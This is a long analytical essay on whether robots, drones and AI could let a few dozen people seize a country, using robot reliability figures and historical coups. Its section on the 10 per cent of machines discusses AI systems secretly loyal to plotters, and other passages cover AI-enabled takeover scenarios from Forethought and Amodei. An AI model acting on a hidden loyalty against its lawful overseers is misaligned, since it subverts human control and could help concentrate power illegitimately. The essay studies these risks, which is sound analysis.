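Most military ground robots use wheels or tracks, which are simple, cheap and easy to repair but bad at stairs, ditches and rubble. Four-legged robots can manage some of these. Boston Dynamics' Spot, the best-known model, climbs stairs and can open a door with an optional arm. The company says it runs for about 90 minutes on a battery. Businesses mostly use Spot for industrial inspection, which is now routine and in which it can repeat a route that a person has taught it. Some police forces have sent one into a dangerous building while an officer steered. Robots do not yet routinely enter unfamiliar buildings and decide for themselves what to do there.

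Humanoid robots are shaped roughly like people, so in principle they could use anything that people have built for themselves. Counts of these robots vary. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 7,000 sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. That total excludes consumer and military models. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* reports that Chinese producers alone shipped 14,400 that year, about eight in ten of the world's total.

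Shipments have risen quickly since. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 in the first half of 2026, according to City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors*. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that another research firm, Counterpoint, counted more than 38,000 in the first nine months.

Few of these humanoid robots do much physical work. Many of the 2025 buyers were research institutions, or companies that wanted data for training AI models. Counterpoint attributes most of the growth in 2026 to service jobs in shops, theme parks and public transport, and describes factory and warehouse use as mostly experimental. IDC disagrees about where the market is heading and sees manufacturing as the main frontier. A senior official at Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, said in autumn 2026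 that the company's humanoid, Atlas, had not yet gone into large-scale use, according to Antena 3's *Peste cinci milioane de roboți lucrează deja în fabricile din întreaga lume*. By comparison, factories around the world use about five million ordinary industrial robots, most of them arms bolted to one spot.

### Handling objects

Shipment figures are weak evidence of what a robot can do with its hands. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* gives unusually detailed figures for one Chinese factory, ZhaoFeng Mechanical, where about a dozen humanoids load metal parts into machines. Over a year they handled more than 60,000 parts with a success rate above 98 per cent.

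When the robots arrived, they couldn't hold the parts steadily and needed about 15,000 practice grasps to learn. Oil on the floor, people walking past and changes in the light disrupted skills that had worked in the laboratory. One loading cycle takes a robot 35 to 40 seconds, while a skilled worker needs about 15. The robots don't yet do harder factory jobs, such as wiring, welding and painting.

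The robots also seem to have done little work. Their reported running time is about 1,000 hours. If that is the total for a dozen robots, each ran for about 80 hours in the year. If each robot ran for 1,000 hours, it handled about five parts an hour. Either way, 98 per cent is a good result for a narrow job that people had set up to suit the robots.

Robots can be very precise when the object they will handle and its rough location are known in advance. At a Shanghai trade fair in September 2026, AgiBot showed a robot inserting optical modules with millimetre accuracy, and Flexiv showed robotic arms plugging memory cards into servers. AgiBot's display was a demonstration, but a Shanghai factory already uses Flexiv's system.

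Researchers are trying to overcome this narrowness with general-purpose control models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Engineers train each model on many tasks, and often on several kinds of robot, instead of programming each job separately. In 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence tested one by asking it to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. It often succeeded, but not reliably. Later that year the company reported that a newer model, which learned from its own attempts and from human corrections, failed about half as often on some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso and assembling boxes.

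These tests matter more here than the factory figures, because a robot that guards people will not have 15,000 chances to practise on the same door. But the developer ran them itself, in homes and workplaces where nobody was trying to make the robot fail.

### Why 98 per cent per step is not enough

Jobs outside a factory usually have many steps, and one bad failure can ruin the job. To fetch something from another floor, a robot has to find the door, grip the handle, pull, get through without catching its arm, find the stairs and so on. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and failures are independent, the chance of completing *n* steps without a failure is *p*^*n*. At 98 per cent per step, the chance of completing 50 steps is about 36 per cent. To finish all 50 nine times in ten, the robot would need to succeed at about 99.8 per cent of steps.

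A robot that notices a mistake can often try again. If it succeeds at a step on the first try with probability *p* and corrects a fraction *c* of its failures, its effective success rate per step is *p* + (1 − *p*)*c*. With *p* at 98 per cent and *c* at 80 per cent, the effective rate is 99.6 per cent, and the chance of finishing a 50-step task rises from 36 to 82 per cent. Improving how robots recover from mistakes may therefore increase reliability more than giving them a steadier grip.

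People can lower a robot's chance of success by locking doors, piling furniture on the stairs or throwing a blanket over a camera. Suppose this cuts the success rate per step from 98 to 90 per cent. A robot that still corrects four-fifths of its failures would effectively succeed at 98 per cent of steps and have a 36 per cent chance of finishing the task. Without any recovery, its chance of finishing would be about half of one per cent. Resistance would probably also make failures harder to correct.

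The assumption that steps fail independently is only approximately true. Failures tend to cluster, because the same oily floor or bad light affects one step after another. At the same average success rate, clustering produces more flawless runs and also more runs in which almost everything goes wrong. A factory average is therefore an even poorer guide to how a robot will perform in a building it has never seen.

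Reliability also determines how many machines one person can supervise. In an invented example, a robot takes one step a minute and calls for help whenever a step fails, and each rescue takes a person five minutes. If 98 per cent of steps succeed, the robot works for about 50 minutes between calls and needs 5 minutes of help in every 55. One person could supervise at most 11 such robots, and only if no two ever called at once. If 90 per cent succeed, the robot works for about 10 minutes between calls, and one person could supervise at most three. It is likely to be true in general that small drops in reliability greatly reduce the number of robots one person can supervise. A supervision ratio measured on a quiet day will be too high for a day when people fight back, because many robots will then need help at the same time.

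### Buildings, strangers and prisoners

The 50 steps are hardest to complete inside a building that the robot doesn't know. Walls weaken radio signals, and a cable can snag on corners. Self-driving cars still need human help, even though they have large sensors, good batteries and clear rules to follow. Steckler notes that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published a dataset of more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars operate. Waymo still employs remote staff in the United States and the Philippines to advise cars in situations they can't handle alone. Nobody has a comparable dataset for the insides of ministries and barracks.

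The Ukrainian robots mostly avoided the problem. In the Kharkiv surrender, they blew up the shelter's entrance and waited for the occupants to come out, and it was soldiers who went inside. This method works if the attacker is willing to wreck the building or kill the people in it. It doesn't help plotters who want to capture a minister alive and keep the ministry working.

Machines are also poor at telling people apart. According to Steckler, the vision systems that drones have usually carried recognise set categories of equipment and personnel fairly well, but are much less reliable when the answer depends on context, such as whether somebody is a combatant or a bystander. The best object-detection models that can run on small devices perform about 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. Deception makes recognition harder still. US Marines once got past an AI surveillance camera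 by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees.

Zinkevych, who has more practical experience with armed robots than almost anyone, doesn't want them to make the final decision. He asked his interviewers how anyone could be sure that a machine would tell friend from foe. He was talking about a war in which the two armies wear different uniforms and are mostly separated by a front line. In a coup, both sides may wear the same uniform and stand in the same corridor, and a soldier can switch sides with no change visible to a camera. Recognising a particular face is much easier, at least in good light, but it doesn't reveal whom that person supports.

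Restraining someone without killing him is probably the hardest task for robots. The prisoners in the Ukrainian surrenders chose to follow the machines because the alternative was being blown up, and human soldiers took charge of them when they arrived. Robots have since taken on a little more of this work. LondonLovesBusiness' *The machines taking the bullets* reports that a Ukrainian special operations unit used ground robots in the summer of 2026 to transport captured Russians, presumably after people had searched and disarmed them.

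A vehicle with a gun can threaten or shoot a prisoner who sits down and refuses to move, but it can't pick him up. A humanoid would need to control a struggling adult without breaking his arm, while keeping its own balance. The factory robots at ZhaoFeng needed thousands of attempts to learn the easier task of holding a metal ring. Locked doors and cameras can do some of a guard's work, but somebody has to put the prisoner in his cell, feed him and deal with him when he falls ill.

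The table compares these abilities. "Routine" means users rely on the machine for everyday work, and "demonstrated" means it has worked in a few reported cases or tests.

| Task | Present machine ability | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Watching an outdoor area | Routine for aerial drones; small ones need constant replacement | Pilots or supervisors, plus people to charge and launch |
| Striking a target outdoors | Routine; about 70–80% of drones with AI-assisted navigation reach the target | Usually at least one pilot per system; an unsourced claim of 3 people for 8–25 drones |
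| Carrying supplies | Routine for wheeled and tracked robots, with frequent losses | Mostly remote drivers, plus loading and repair crews |
| Holding a fixed position | Demonstrated once for 45 days | Remote operators, and servicing every 48 hours |
| Attacking a fortified position | Demonstrated several times; a reported attack by 28 robots apparently failed | Over 100 people for several dozen machines in the best-documented case; infantry secured the position |
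| Accepting a surrender | Demonstrated, with prisoners who cooperated | Remote operators, then soldiers to take custody |
| Moving through an unfamiliar building | Demonstrated with a person steering; unreliable without one | Usually one operator per robot |
| Opening doors and handling objects | Routine for a few fixed factory tasks, at about 98% per part in one factory; much less dependable elsewhere | Engineers to adapt each workplace; help after failures |
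| Telling friend from foe | Fair for set categories of vehicle and person; poor where context decides | A person makes the judgment |
| Restraining an unwilling person without serious injury | No dependable ability | People do it |

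## Do the limits of robots keep the trusted armed circle large?

Robots can watch a street, carry supplies and destroy a vehicle, but arresting a minister and keeping him in a cell still takes people. If the plotters had to trust all those people, a group of a few dozen could not seize a country. Four arguments support the view that the limits of robots keep the trusted circle large: no machine can fill some posts, machines need people to support them, control is harder to automate than destruction, and a ruler has to hold power for much longer than it takes to seize it.

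Military writers have made most of these arguments about wars between states, whereas coup plotters are trying to take over a state that already employs soldiers, police and jailers.

### Posts that machines cannot fill

Suppose that machines cannot fill a fraction *f* of the posts. However good they become at the rest, the trusted circle cannot be smaller than

*L* + *Pfr*.

In the worked example, with *f* at 10 per cent, that is 60 people. Better drones would not change this figure unless they could do one of the remaining jobs. The limit is similar to Amdahl's law in computer science, under which a program can never run more than ten times faster if a tenth of it has to run at its old speed.

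A minimum of sixty is probably too low. The remaining jobs would include arresting people, guarding them, and persuading a hostile commander to keep his troops in barracks. People doing these jobs would probably understand what they were part of. If nine in ten had to share the aim, the minimum would rise to 100. Prisoners also need guards day and night, so the guards would have to work in shifts.

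Plotters could get around this by choosing a plan with fewer such posts. At least one army has already done something similar. Noahpinion's *The future of war is the future of society* quotes a report from the Ukrainian front which found very little infantry in forward positions, while most units had at least a platoon of ground robots. The army reduced the number of posts at the front by relying more on machines, although no robot could do everything an infantryman does.

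The 2026 forum post *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* applies this reasoning to seizures of power involving Mythos, an Anthropic AI model with strong hacking abilities. It argues that a small group would not need overwhelming force if it could disrupt important digital systems at the right moment. Such disruption may be enough to bring down a government, but it doesn't install a new one.

The Ukrainian example is also an imperfect guide to controlling a capital city. A thin line of infantry can work at the front because drones can kill whoever crosses it, but a capital is full of people whom a new ruler wants alive and at work. The minimum size of the trusted armed circle could therefore fall a long way, but not to zero as long as the plan requires holding anyone prisoner.

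### The people behind the machines

In 2013, users of an internet forum argued about how many people a robot army would need. One guessed that building it would take as many programmers as Microsoft had employees and as many engineers and factory workers as Boeing had. That came to about 270,000 people, or 0.22 per cent of the 120 million Americans fit for military service. The user then doubled the figure to allow for maintenance and logistics.

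Another user objected that the comparison should be with the actual armed forces, which number a few million. If they number two million, 270,000 is about 13 per cent. He also thought the estimate missed most of the work, because even a robot that decides when to fire needs somebody to load it, fuel it and position it. He called this the difference between lethal autonomy and operational autonomy.

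His evidence was the crew size of large military drones. According to the US Air Force, keeping one Predator in the air for 24 hours took about 168 people, and the larger Global Hawk took 300. An F-16 fighter needed fewer than 100 people per mission. A third user pointed out that an F-16 can stay up for only three or four hours, so the Predator probably needed fewer people per hour in the air. Hours in the air are the better measure for watching a place continuously.

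Small drones have since reduced the number of people needed per machine. The Ukrainian brigade that attacked using only machines in December 2024 needed roughly two people per machine, but that was for a single operation, not round-the-clock cover. AI has also taken over much of the programming and analysis. The 2013 sceptic expected robots to be unable to make an army's strategic decisions for at least twenty years. That forecast now looks too cautious about planning, although commanders still make the decisions.

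The physical work has changed much less. Global Security Review's *Beyond the Body Count* lists the people a robotic force would still need: operators, maintainers, analysts, communications specialists and logisticians. AI can do much of the analysts' work, but it can't do physical maintenance such as changing a wheel. The front-line report that Noahpinion quotes adds that ground robots take more skill and training to use, so they have also created new jobs that are hard to fill.

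Miles Yu, a military historian, expects much of this support to be automated. In Yu, Roberts and Cagaptay (2025), *Today's Soldier and the Current Military Revolution*, he forecasts that autonomous drones will deliver supplies, AI will run supply chains, and Chinese soldiers will direct robots more than they fight. He gives no figures for how far any army has progressed, so his essay is better evidence of armies' goals than of their current abilities.

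History offers some support for the argument that machines need people. Davidson told Filan that he knew of no case in which an arms manufacturer had used its own weapons to stage a coup. He thinks one reason is that the weapons need soldiers, who are trained by the army and committed to the rule of law. Another is that several companies supply each army and would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the first obstacle, and a single dominant AI supplier could remove the second.

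But most of the people behind a machine need not know about any plot. Another participant in the 2013 debate thought the real danger was that a country would build a robot army in the normal way and someone would later take control of it. In that case, the 270,000 builders would have finished their work before there was a plot to keep secret.

The machines would still need crews. In the worked example, machines reduced the trusted circle because each needed only 0.1 trusted people, or one for every ten machines. With two people per machine, that holds only if no more than one in twenty crew members has to know the aim. The aim is hard to hide from an operator who watches live video of what his machine is doing, but much easier to hide from a mechanic who charges batteries in a shed.

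Plotters might also use the robots to force the maintenance crews to work, as one user suggested in 2013. The sceptic replied that those crews would have to launch the machines that were supposed to threaten them. Sending drones from another base would only work if the crews there were willing, and by then the plotters would be fighting a civil war. This is a good reply for machines that need people before every mission, as almost all do now, but it would be a weak one for machines that could run unattended for months.

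### Destroying and controlling

An essay published by the Hoover Institution gives three reasons why armies will continue to need people. The first is that political control requires armies to occupy land and control the people on it, which firepower cannot do. The second is that AI is unlikely to match the judgement of experienced soldiers. The third is that wars are contests of national will, in which a society's involvement matters more than precise weapons.

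Evidence from Ukraine fits the point about control. Another Hoover Institution article reports that attack drones cause more casualties there than any other weapon, yet Ukraine's leading problem is that Russia can replace its soldiers more easily than Ukraine can. *The US Is Unprepared for the Next War* (2025), whose author spoke to fighters from both armies, finds that drones make any movement above ground extremely dangerous but taking territory still requires soldiers.

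Defense.info's *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force* discusses the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon's claim that mass-produced drones have replaced artillery along a static front of about 600 miles. If so, drones have taken over the role that Pétain's saying gives to artillery, while people still fill the infantry's role. Ferguson (2025) traces the United States' attempts to replace numbers with technology back to the first nuclear weapons and treats AI and unmanned systems as the latest form.

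Control is harder to automate than attack partly because a guard has to succeed continuously, while an attacker can try again after a failure. If each drone has a 70 per cent chance of reaching its target and the chances are independent, at least one of three will get there 97 per cent of the time. A machine that guarded a prisoner with 99.9 per cent reliability in each hour would have only about a 49 per cent chance of getting through 30 days without a failure.

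Software may also have trouble negotiating with a hostile general, even though it can talk to him and may be more persuasive than most people. A general who is thinking of giving way wants a promise about what will happen to him and his men from someone with the authority to keep it, and he may not believe that the software speaks for that person. The plotters could negotiate by telephone themselves, but there are few of them and they would all be busy.

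A new ruler usually also needs a working state, with tax offices that collect taxes and power stations that run. Machines that are good at destroying buildings help little with either.

The Hoover Institution essay's other two reasons, soldiers' moral judgement and national will, support the argument less. Moral judgement is valuable to a lawful army, but plotters fear it because it leads soldiers to refuse unlawful orders. A ruler who wants to frighten a crowd might prefer a machine without it. The evidence that AI lacks judgement is also thin. The essay points out that FPV drones still have pilots, but this shows only what drone software could do when the essay was written, not what it will be able to do later. Plotters seldom have national will on their side, and they may win without it if most people stay at home.

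A more serious weakness in Pétain's point is that the people needed to occupy the ground in a coup are already there, as the state's own police and guards. If they believe an order is lawful, they will arrest and guard people without any robots and without joining the plot. The plotters then need only enough force to deter others from interfering, and drones can supply some of it.

Davidson told Filan how this might work for a president with an army of loyal robots. The president would use no more force than he had to, because he would want people to keep seeing him as legitimate. If protesters came, he would order the drones to make them go home, probably without shooting everyone. He would sack and jail officials who refused to cooperate.

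That account assumes machines far better than today's, since current drones can kill people in a crowd but can't push the crowd back. Even with such machines, somebody would have to run the jail. Under the president in Davidson's scenario, this would presumably be the ordinary prison service, whose staff would be following orders that looked legal.

### Holding power

A coup in the capital may take only a day, but the new ruler then has to govern for years. Davidson mentions a Ghanaian military government that gave way to widespread discontent. He gives no date, but he probably means the one that ruled from 1972 to 1979.

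General Ignatius Acheampong led Ghana's military government for its first six years. By 1977, growing nonviolent opposition from students, lawyers and other organised groups was limiting what the government could do, according to GhanaWeb's *The National Redemption Council Years, 1972-79*. EAUMF's *March 30, 1978* recounts that in July 1977, after repeated strikes by professionals, the ruling council announced a timetable for a return to civilian rule.

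Acheampong wanted a compromise he called Union Government, in which soldiers, police and civilians would rule together and political parties would remain illegal. University students and associations of lawyers, university teachers, nurses and doctors led the opposition to it, according to *The third Ghana coup, 1978*. Afrane counts 10 strikes in 1977 and 23 in 1978. Nurses across the country stopped work for 25 days, and oil refinery workers for 11.

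Acheampong held his referendum in March 1978, but few people voted. In July his fellow officers made him resign and replaced him with General Fred Akuffo. The next year, according to *1978*, a short history of Akuffo's government, junior officers overthrew him two weeks before the planned elections. They executed both him and Acheampong, but the elections went ahead and Ghana returned to civilian government.

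This supports the claim that soldiers cannot run a country alone, but with some reservations. The regime lasted five years before it promised to give up power, and by then Ghana's economy was a disaster. Afrane also says that most of the strikes were about working conditions, so strikers were not necessarily trying to end military rule. Officers removed Acheampong, and civilian refusal seems to have worked mainly by persuading the army that he had become a liability. That would not work on an army of machines that obeyed only him.

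Jerry Rawlings, whom the junior officers had brought to power in 1979, seized power again at the end of 1981, in the coup that began with only ten soldiers. He stayed in office until 2001, first as a military ruler and later as an elected president. Such a small force was enough to start his long rule because most of the state and the army went along with it afterwards.

No well-established figure exists for how many security personnel a ruler needs against mass protest. American military planners have long used a rule of thumb of about 20 for every 1,000 inhabitants when a population is in revolt. The rule comes from a few past campaigns against insurgents, which differ from strikes, but it gives a sense of scale. For a country of 10 million people, roughly Ghana's population in the late 1970s, it implies 200,000 soldiers and police.

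Ghana's army had about 10,000 soldiers in 1966. None of the country's military governments had close to 200,000, or needed that many as long as most people went to work and obeyed the law. A new ruler could therefore govern with a small force if people accepted him but would need a vast one if they didn't, and plotters cannot know in advance how the public will react.

Forethought replies that AI workers could replace strikers and disobedient officials, and eventually even the supporters who had helped the ruler take power. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson argues that the Industrial Revolution helped democracy emerge by making a free and educated population useful to a country, and that AI could make such a population unnecessary.

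Much of the reply depends on who goes on strike, as Ghana shows. Lawyers and university teachers led much of the opposition to Acheampong, and AI can already do a good part of their work. It can do less of a doctor's work, and it can't do a nurse's bedside work. A ruler facing the same strikes today might keep courts and lecture courses running imperfectly, but his hospitals would still be short of nurses.

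Forethought says its main assumption is that AI will surpass the best human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, and will be able to control robots that can completely replace soldiers and manual workers. Such robots do not exist. Even when they do, a ruler would need a great many of them ready when people stopped work. Forethought calculates that AI companies might be able to run millions or billions of AI workers by 2030, if the software became as efficient as the human brain. But those workers would be copies of software, which can be made quickly, while robots have to be built in factories.

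A capable robot that worked 20 hours a day could replace two and a half people who each worked 8. If a million essential manual workers went on strike, a ruler would therefore need 400,000 robots to replace them. That is about ten times as many humanoids as producers shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026. Forethought cites an estimate that humanoids now cost about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. At that price, a country might buy hundreds of thousands of them for ordinary commercial reasons, and they would already be in the country when a later ruler needed them.

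The reply also assumes that the AI workers keep running. They need electricity, working data centres and people to repair both. Until robots can do the repairs, a strike by a few thousand power workers and technicians could shut the AI workers down. A ruler could pay these people well or put guards over them, but he would depend on them more than any previous ruler did.

### Many people, or many trusted people?

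The four arguments together show that a seizure of power needs many people. Whether many of them must be trusted is a separate question, not least because nobody has to keep the aim secret after the takeover.

The table combines the section's figures. As before, the takeover itself has 1,000 posts. Machines fill 900 of them, each supported by two people, and one in twenty of those people knows the aim. People fill the other 100 posts, and nine in ten of them know the aim. The country has 10 million inhabitants, who resist enough to require 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants. All these numbers are illustrative, and the posts cover a single shift.

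| Work | People | People who must know the aim beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the plot | 10 | 10 |
| Filling posts that machines cannot fill | 100 | 90 |
| Operating and supporting 900 machines | 1,800 | 90 |
| Holding the country afterwards | 200,000 | 0 |
| Total | 201,910 | 190 |

The trusted circle is fewer than one in a thousand of the people involved, but it is still much larger than a few dozen, so in this example the limits of robots prevent a group that small from seizing power. But this result depends mostly on the 100 posts that machines can't fill. If the state's ordinary police and guards filled those posts and only one in twenty of them had to know the aim, the circle would fall from 190 people to 105 without any improvement in the robots.

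Rulers also need people to keep obeying them after they take power, which the table leaves out. The 200,000 people who hold the country can't leak the plot, because it is already over, but they can refuse to keep serving. Acheampong was safe from informers in 1978, but he lost power when his officers turned on him. Weak robots therefore do more to preserve people's power to refuse than to make a plot hard to keep secret.

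The informed share probably varies a lot between countries. In the United States, soldiers are loyal to the law and would question an unlawful order at once, so plotters would need supporters in many posts where soldiers in a less scrupulous army would simply obey. The argument for a large trusted circle is therefore strongest for a military coup in an established democracy. It is weaker for a head of state whose orders soldiers and police already have a legal duty to follow, since he can ask for most of what he needs through a series of orders that each look lawful.

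## Could a few dozen loyal people with drones be enough?

Drones can already hit most things in the open, and many cost only a few hundred dollars. If plotters could seize power just by carrying out a few visible strikes and frightening some commanders, they wouldn't need most of the guards, jailers and negotiators whom robots can't replace.

Several well-known writers on AI hold some version of this view. Most assume drones far better than today's, and some are discussing how a ruler keeps power rather than how anyone takes it.

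### Where the figure of 10,000 drones comes from

The most precise number comes from the episode notes for Davidson's April 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast about AI. According to the notes, history suggests that "maybe only 10,000 obedient military drones could seize power".

The host, Rob Wiblin, asked Davidson how few robots could stage a coup, and whether it would take millions. Davidson replied that plotters don't have to defeat the army. Coups have succeeded by taking symbolic targets, arresting the politicians in power and stopping other forces from acting, sometimes with just a few battalions. If the AI were also very good at political strategy, including building alliances and seeming more powerful than it was, he thought perhaps 10,000 drones would be enough, though he didn't calculate this number.

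The number therefore rests on an analogy with battalions. Three battalions of 600 make 1,800 soldiers, so 10,000 drones would be five or six for each soldier they replaced. That would be generous if drones could do a soldier's job, but flying drones can't arrest a minister, however many there are. The episode notes also omit Davidson's condition about political strategy, which may matter more than the drones. If an AI builds alliances for the plotters, their human allies could make the arrests.

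The number of drones means little unless we know what each can do. In the May 2026 essay that DeLong reposted, Noah Smith writes that Ukraine uses around 60,000 FPV drones a day. Ukraine has still not driven out the Russian army. At that rate, 10,000 drones would last about four hours, and they would cost $5 million at the $500 apiece that Azhnyuk quotes. Most FPV drones also destroy themselves when they hit something. Davidson must mean machines that stay, watch and threaten.

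Those 10,000 drones would also have to operate with almost no crew. If "a few dozen" again means 40 people, 10 of them leaders, each of the other 30 would have to look after about 333 drones. Ukraine's December 2024 attack used two people per machine, and at that ratio 10,000 machines would need 20,000 people. Even the best ratio claimed for a system in use, three people for 8 to 25 drones, would require 1,200 to 3,750 people. And if each drone flew for half an hour and then charged for an hour, only about 3,300 would be in the air at once, and the fleet would make 160,000 landings a day.

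A small group would also have to acquire the drones without anyone stopping it. Forethought says building a significant military force today takes many people a long time, so others would notice and shut it down. It expects this to change once AI can design weapons and run factories without human workers. In one of its scenarios, a company's chief executive orders his robot workforce to make an army of tiny drones, then declares himself acting head of state while thousands of them patrol the capital. But Forethought says all the main risks it describes depend on AI much more advanced than today's. It also considers a direct, secret build-up by a chief executive less plausible than one that follows the company's rise to dominance in ordinary industry.

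Davidson agreed with Wiblin that a president might ally with such a company and shield it from the law. That would make the plot more plausible, but the plotters would then include the head of state, who already commands soldiers and police.

### When most of the machines do nothing

On the podcast AXRP, Filan suggested that a coup would be harder to start if an army's AI systems were as diverse as people. Davidson replied that 10 per cent of the systems would be enough. He was assuming that those systems would be secretly loyal and that the other 90 per cent would be inactive.

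The claim depends mostly on what the other 90 per cent of the machines do. If more than one in nine of them resisted, the resisters would outnumber the loyal machines. Soldiers in a human army can disagree, and some may resist while others wait, but machines running the same software would probably all respond the same way. Their designers would have determined that response long before the crisis, perhaps without thinking about coups.

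Training machines to refuse unlawful orders would not solve this problem. A machine might refuse to join a coup but then wait for orders from someone with clear authority, as Davidson's 90 per cent do. Training it to fight coups on its own judgement would also be risky, because it might mistake a lawful change of government for a coup.

The remark assumes an army made up largely of autonomous machines, and no such army exists. If one did, secretly controlling its machines would be a much better plan for a small group than finding 10,000 drones of its own. The state would have bought the machines and would be paying their crews, who wouldn't need to know about the plot. The trusted circle might include only the few people who controlled the secret loyalty.

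### What Smith and Amodei expect from drones

Smith, an economics writer, made the broadest version of the argument in *Drones will cause an upheaval of society like we haven’t seen in 700 years*, a Quartz essay from about 2014. Guns are cheap, and most people can learn to use one in their spare time. So for centuries, Smith argues, anyone who wanted to win wars had to motivate large numbers of ordinary people, and even Stalin and Mao had to win popular support. Once autonomous drones cost less than infantry at any scale, a few "Robot Lords" could ignore what everybody else wanted.

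Smith is arguing about who can hold power in the long run, and he doesn't say how many people could take it. His argument also depends on machines that did not exist when he wrote, since he said the drones of the time were remote-control weapons with human operators. He claimed vindication in Noahpinion in November 2025. The war in Ukraine does bear out his forecast that drones would displace infantry, but the political part of his forecast remains untested. He also wrote in the Noahpinion piece that the supply of skilled operators limits how many drones an army can use at once.

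The history in that later essay also gives reason to doubt that small groups would benefit first. Most of the bow and stirrup technology that made the Mongols formidable was about a thousand years old by the time of Genghis Khan. He added organisation, including ways to stop commanders who were days apart from betraying him. Smith finds similar delays with gunpowder and the weapons of the world wars. If new weapons mainly help those who can organise many people, a few dozen people with drones would start at a disadvantage, unless AI could do the organising.

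In his 2026 essay, Smith makes stronger claims about the drones that exist now. He says they cause about 96 per cent of Russian casualties and that every army not built around them is obsolete. But he is writing about wars between states, and he concedes that armies can't yet hold territory without people.

The economist Brad DeLong thinks Smith is broadly right but doesn't know what happens when both sides understand drones. Mandle (2026), writing for the US Army War College, argues that drones have not made conventional armies obsolete and suggests that any revolution in warfare may depend on full autonomy. DeLong's uncertainty matters more for a coup, because the government would probably have drones too, and many more people to fly them.

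In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes a swarm of millions or billions of fully automated armed drones. Powerful AI would control each drone locally, and an even more powerful AI would coordinate them all. He thinks such a swarm could defeat any army in the world and suppress dissent by following every citizen around. He defines powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and thinks it could arrive within one or two years but might take considerably longer. He acknowledges that drone warfare in Ukraine is not yet fully autonomous.

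Amodei's main fear is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that one person or a handful could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He worries most about governments, starting with China's. He ranks AI companies last because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and because much of what they would have to build would be illegal or highly suspicious. He has an obvious interest in ranking companies like his own last, but his reasons are good. He also wants AI companies to be closely scrutinized and suggests that they publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware.

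### When a few dozen people tried it

Small armed groups without drones have tried to take over whole countries. The figures for these four attempts are approximate, and accounts of the Haitian plot still conflict.

| Attempt | Attackers | The state | Allies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comoros, 1978 | About 50 mercenaries | About 300,000 people; a small army and an unpopular militia | An exiled former president | The government fell at once, and the former president returned to office |
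| Seychelles, 1981 | About 50 mercenaries | About 65,000 people; a small army founded four years earlier | Supporters of an exiled former president; some South African officials | The attack failed at the airport, and most of the attackers fled abroad |
| Comoros, 1995 | About 30 mercenaries | Under 500,000 people; a small army | Some local soldiers and politicians | The attackers captured the president, but surrendered to French troops about a week later |
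| Haiti, 2021 | Allegedly about 28 people, mostly former Colombian soldiers | About 11 million people; a weak police force and a tiny army | Allegedly some Haitian politicians and officials | The president died, but the attackers gained no control of the state |

Bob Denard, a French mercenary, led both attacks on the Comoros. In 1978 he targeted Ali Soilih, who had dismissed much of the civil service and relied on a youth militia that many people feared. Denard had a claim to legitimacy because he brought Ahmed Abdallah, a former president he had helped depose in 1975, and crowds welcomed the mercenaries.

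Keeping Abdallah in office took many more people than putting him there. For the next eleven years, Denard and his officers ran a presidential guard of around 500, most of them Comorian. In 1989 Abdallah died in a shooting at his palace, in disputed circumstances, and France forced Denard to leave.

He returned in 1995 with fewer men and quickly captured another president, but this time France sent several hundred troops. Davidson told Wiblin that foreign governments rarely manage to reverse a coup, even in weak countries. The Comoros in 1995 and Gabon in 1964 are exceptions, but both were small former French colonies. Davidson is probably right about a large country with nuclear weapons.

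In the Seychelles, Mike Hoare's mercenaries planned to overthrow President France-Albert René and bring back James Mancham, whom René had deposed in 1977. A customs officer found a weapon as they arrived, and after a fight at the airport most of them escaped to South Africa on a hijacked airliner. A group of 50 with no reserves could not recover from one piece of bad luck like this, though an army might have.

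Haiti's institutions were already close to collapse in July 2021. Most parliamentary seats were vacant, and President Jovenel Moïse's guards seem to have put up little resistance when attackers came to his home. The attackers killed him, but the police did not start taking orders from whoever had sent the attackers, and within days police and local residents had caught most of the suspects. Moïse had chosen Ariel Henry as prime minister two days before the attack, and after a short dispute over the succession, Henry took office with the support of foreign diplomats. Some of the Colombian attackers later said they had thought they were helping to carry out an arrest. If so, some members of even this small group did not know the plan, and the informed share was below 1.

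Only Denard's first attack gave the attackers lasting control. One success in four attempts is consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from about 1 to 81 per cent, and even that range assumes the four are a random sample. They aren't, because people remember these attempts for their strangeness, and many plots that the police stopped early are probably missing from the record.

The 1978 attack on the Comoros shows that about 50 people can seize a country under favourable conditions. The ruler was unpopular, a replacement was ready, and no foreign power stepped in. But the Comoros had a tiny population, and the same proportion of attackers in a country of 10 million would be about 1,700 people, though nobody has shown that the number needed rises in proportion to population.

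### What small teams with drones can destroy

Drones greatly increase the damage that a few people can do. Smith quotes an account of Hedgehog 2025, a NATO exercise in Estonia with more than 16,000 troops from 12 countries. In one scenario, a team of about 10 Ukrainians played the enemy against an attacking battle group of several thousand. In about half a day, the team destroyed 17 armoured vehicles on paper and made 30 mock strikes on other targets. According to one organiser of the opposing side, the NATO troops never took out its drone teams.

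That result is impressive, but the troops made it easy. One participant remembered them walking around undisguised and parking tents and vehicles in plain view. The Ukrainians had also gained their skills in a real war, belonged to a larger opposing force, and weren't being shot at. An army that trained against drones for a year would presumably do better. The exercise also tested whether the team could stop an advance across open country, not whether ten people could make several thousand soldiers obey them.

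Covert operations give better evidence about preparation. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service used 117 drones to attack aircraft at several Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials later estimated that about 20 were hit and perhaps half of those destroyed. Even by the lower estimate, cheap drones did serious damage to planes that Russia would struggle to replace.

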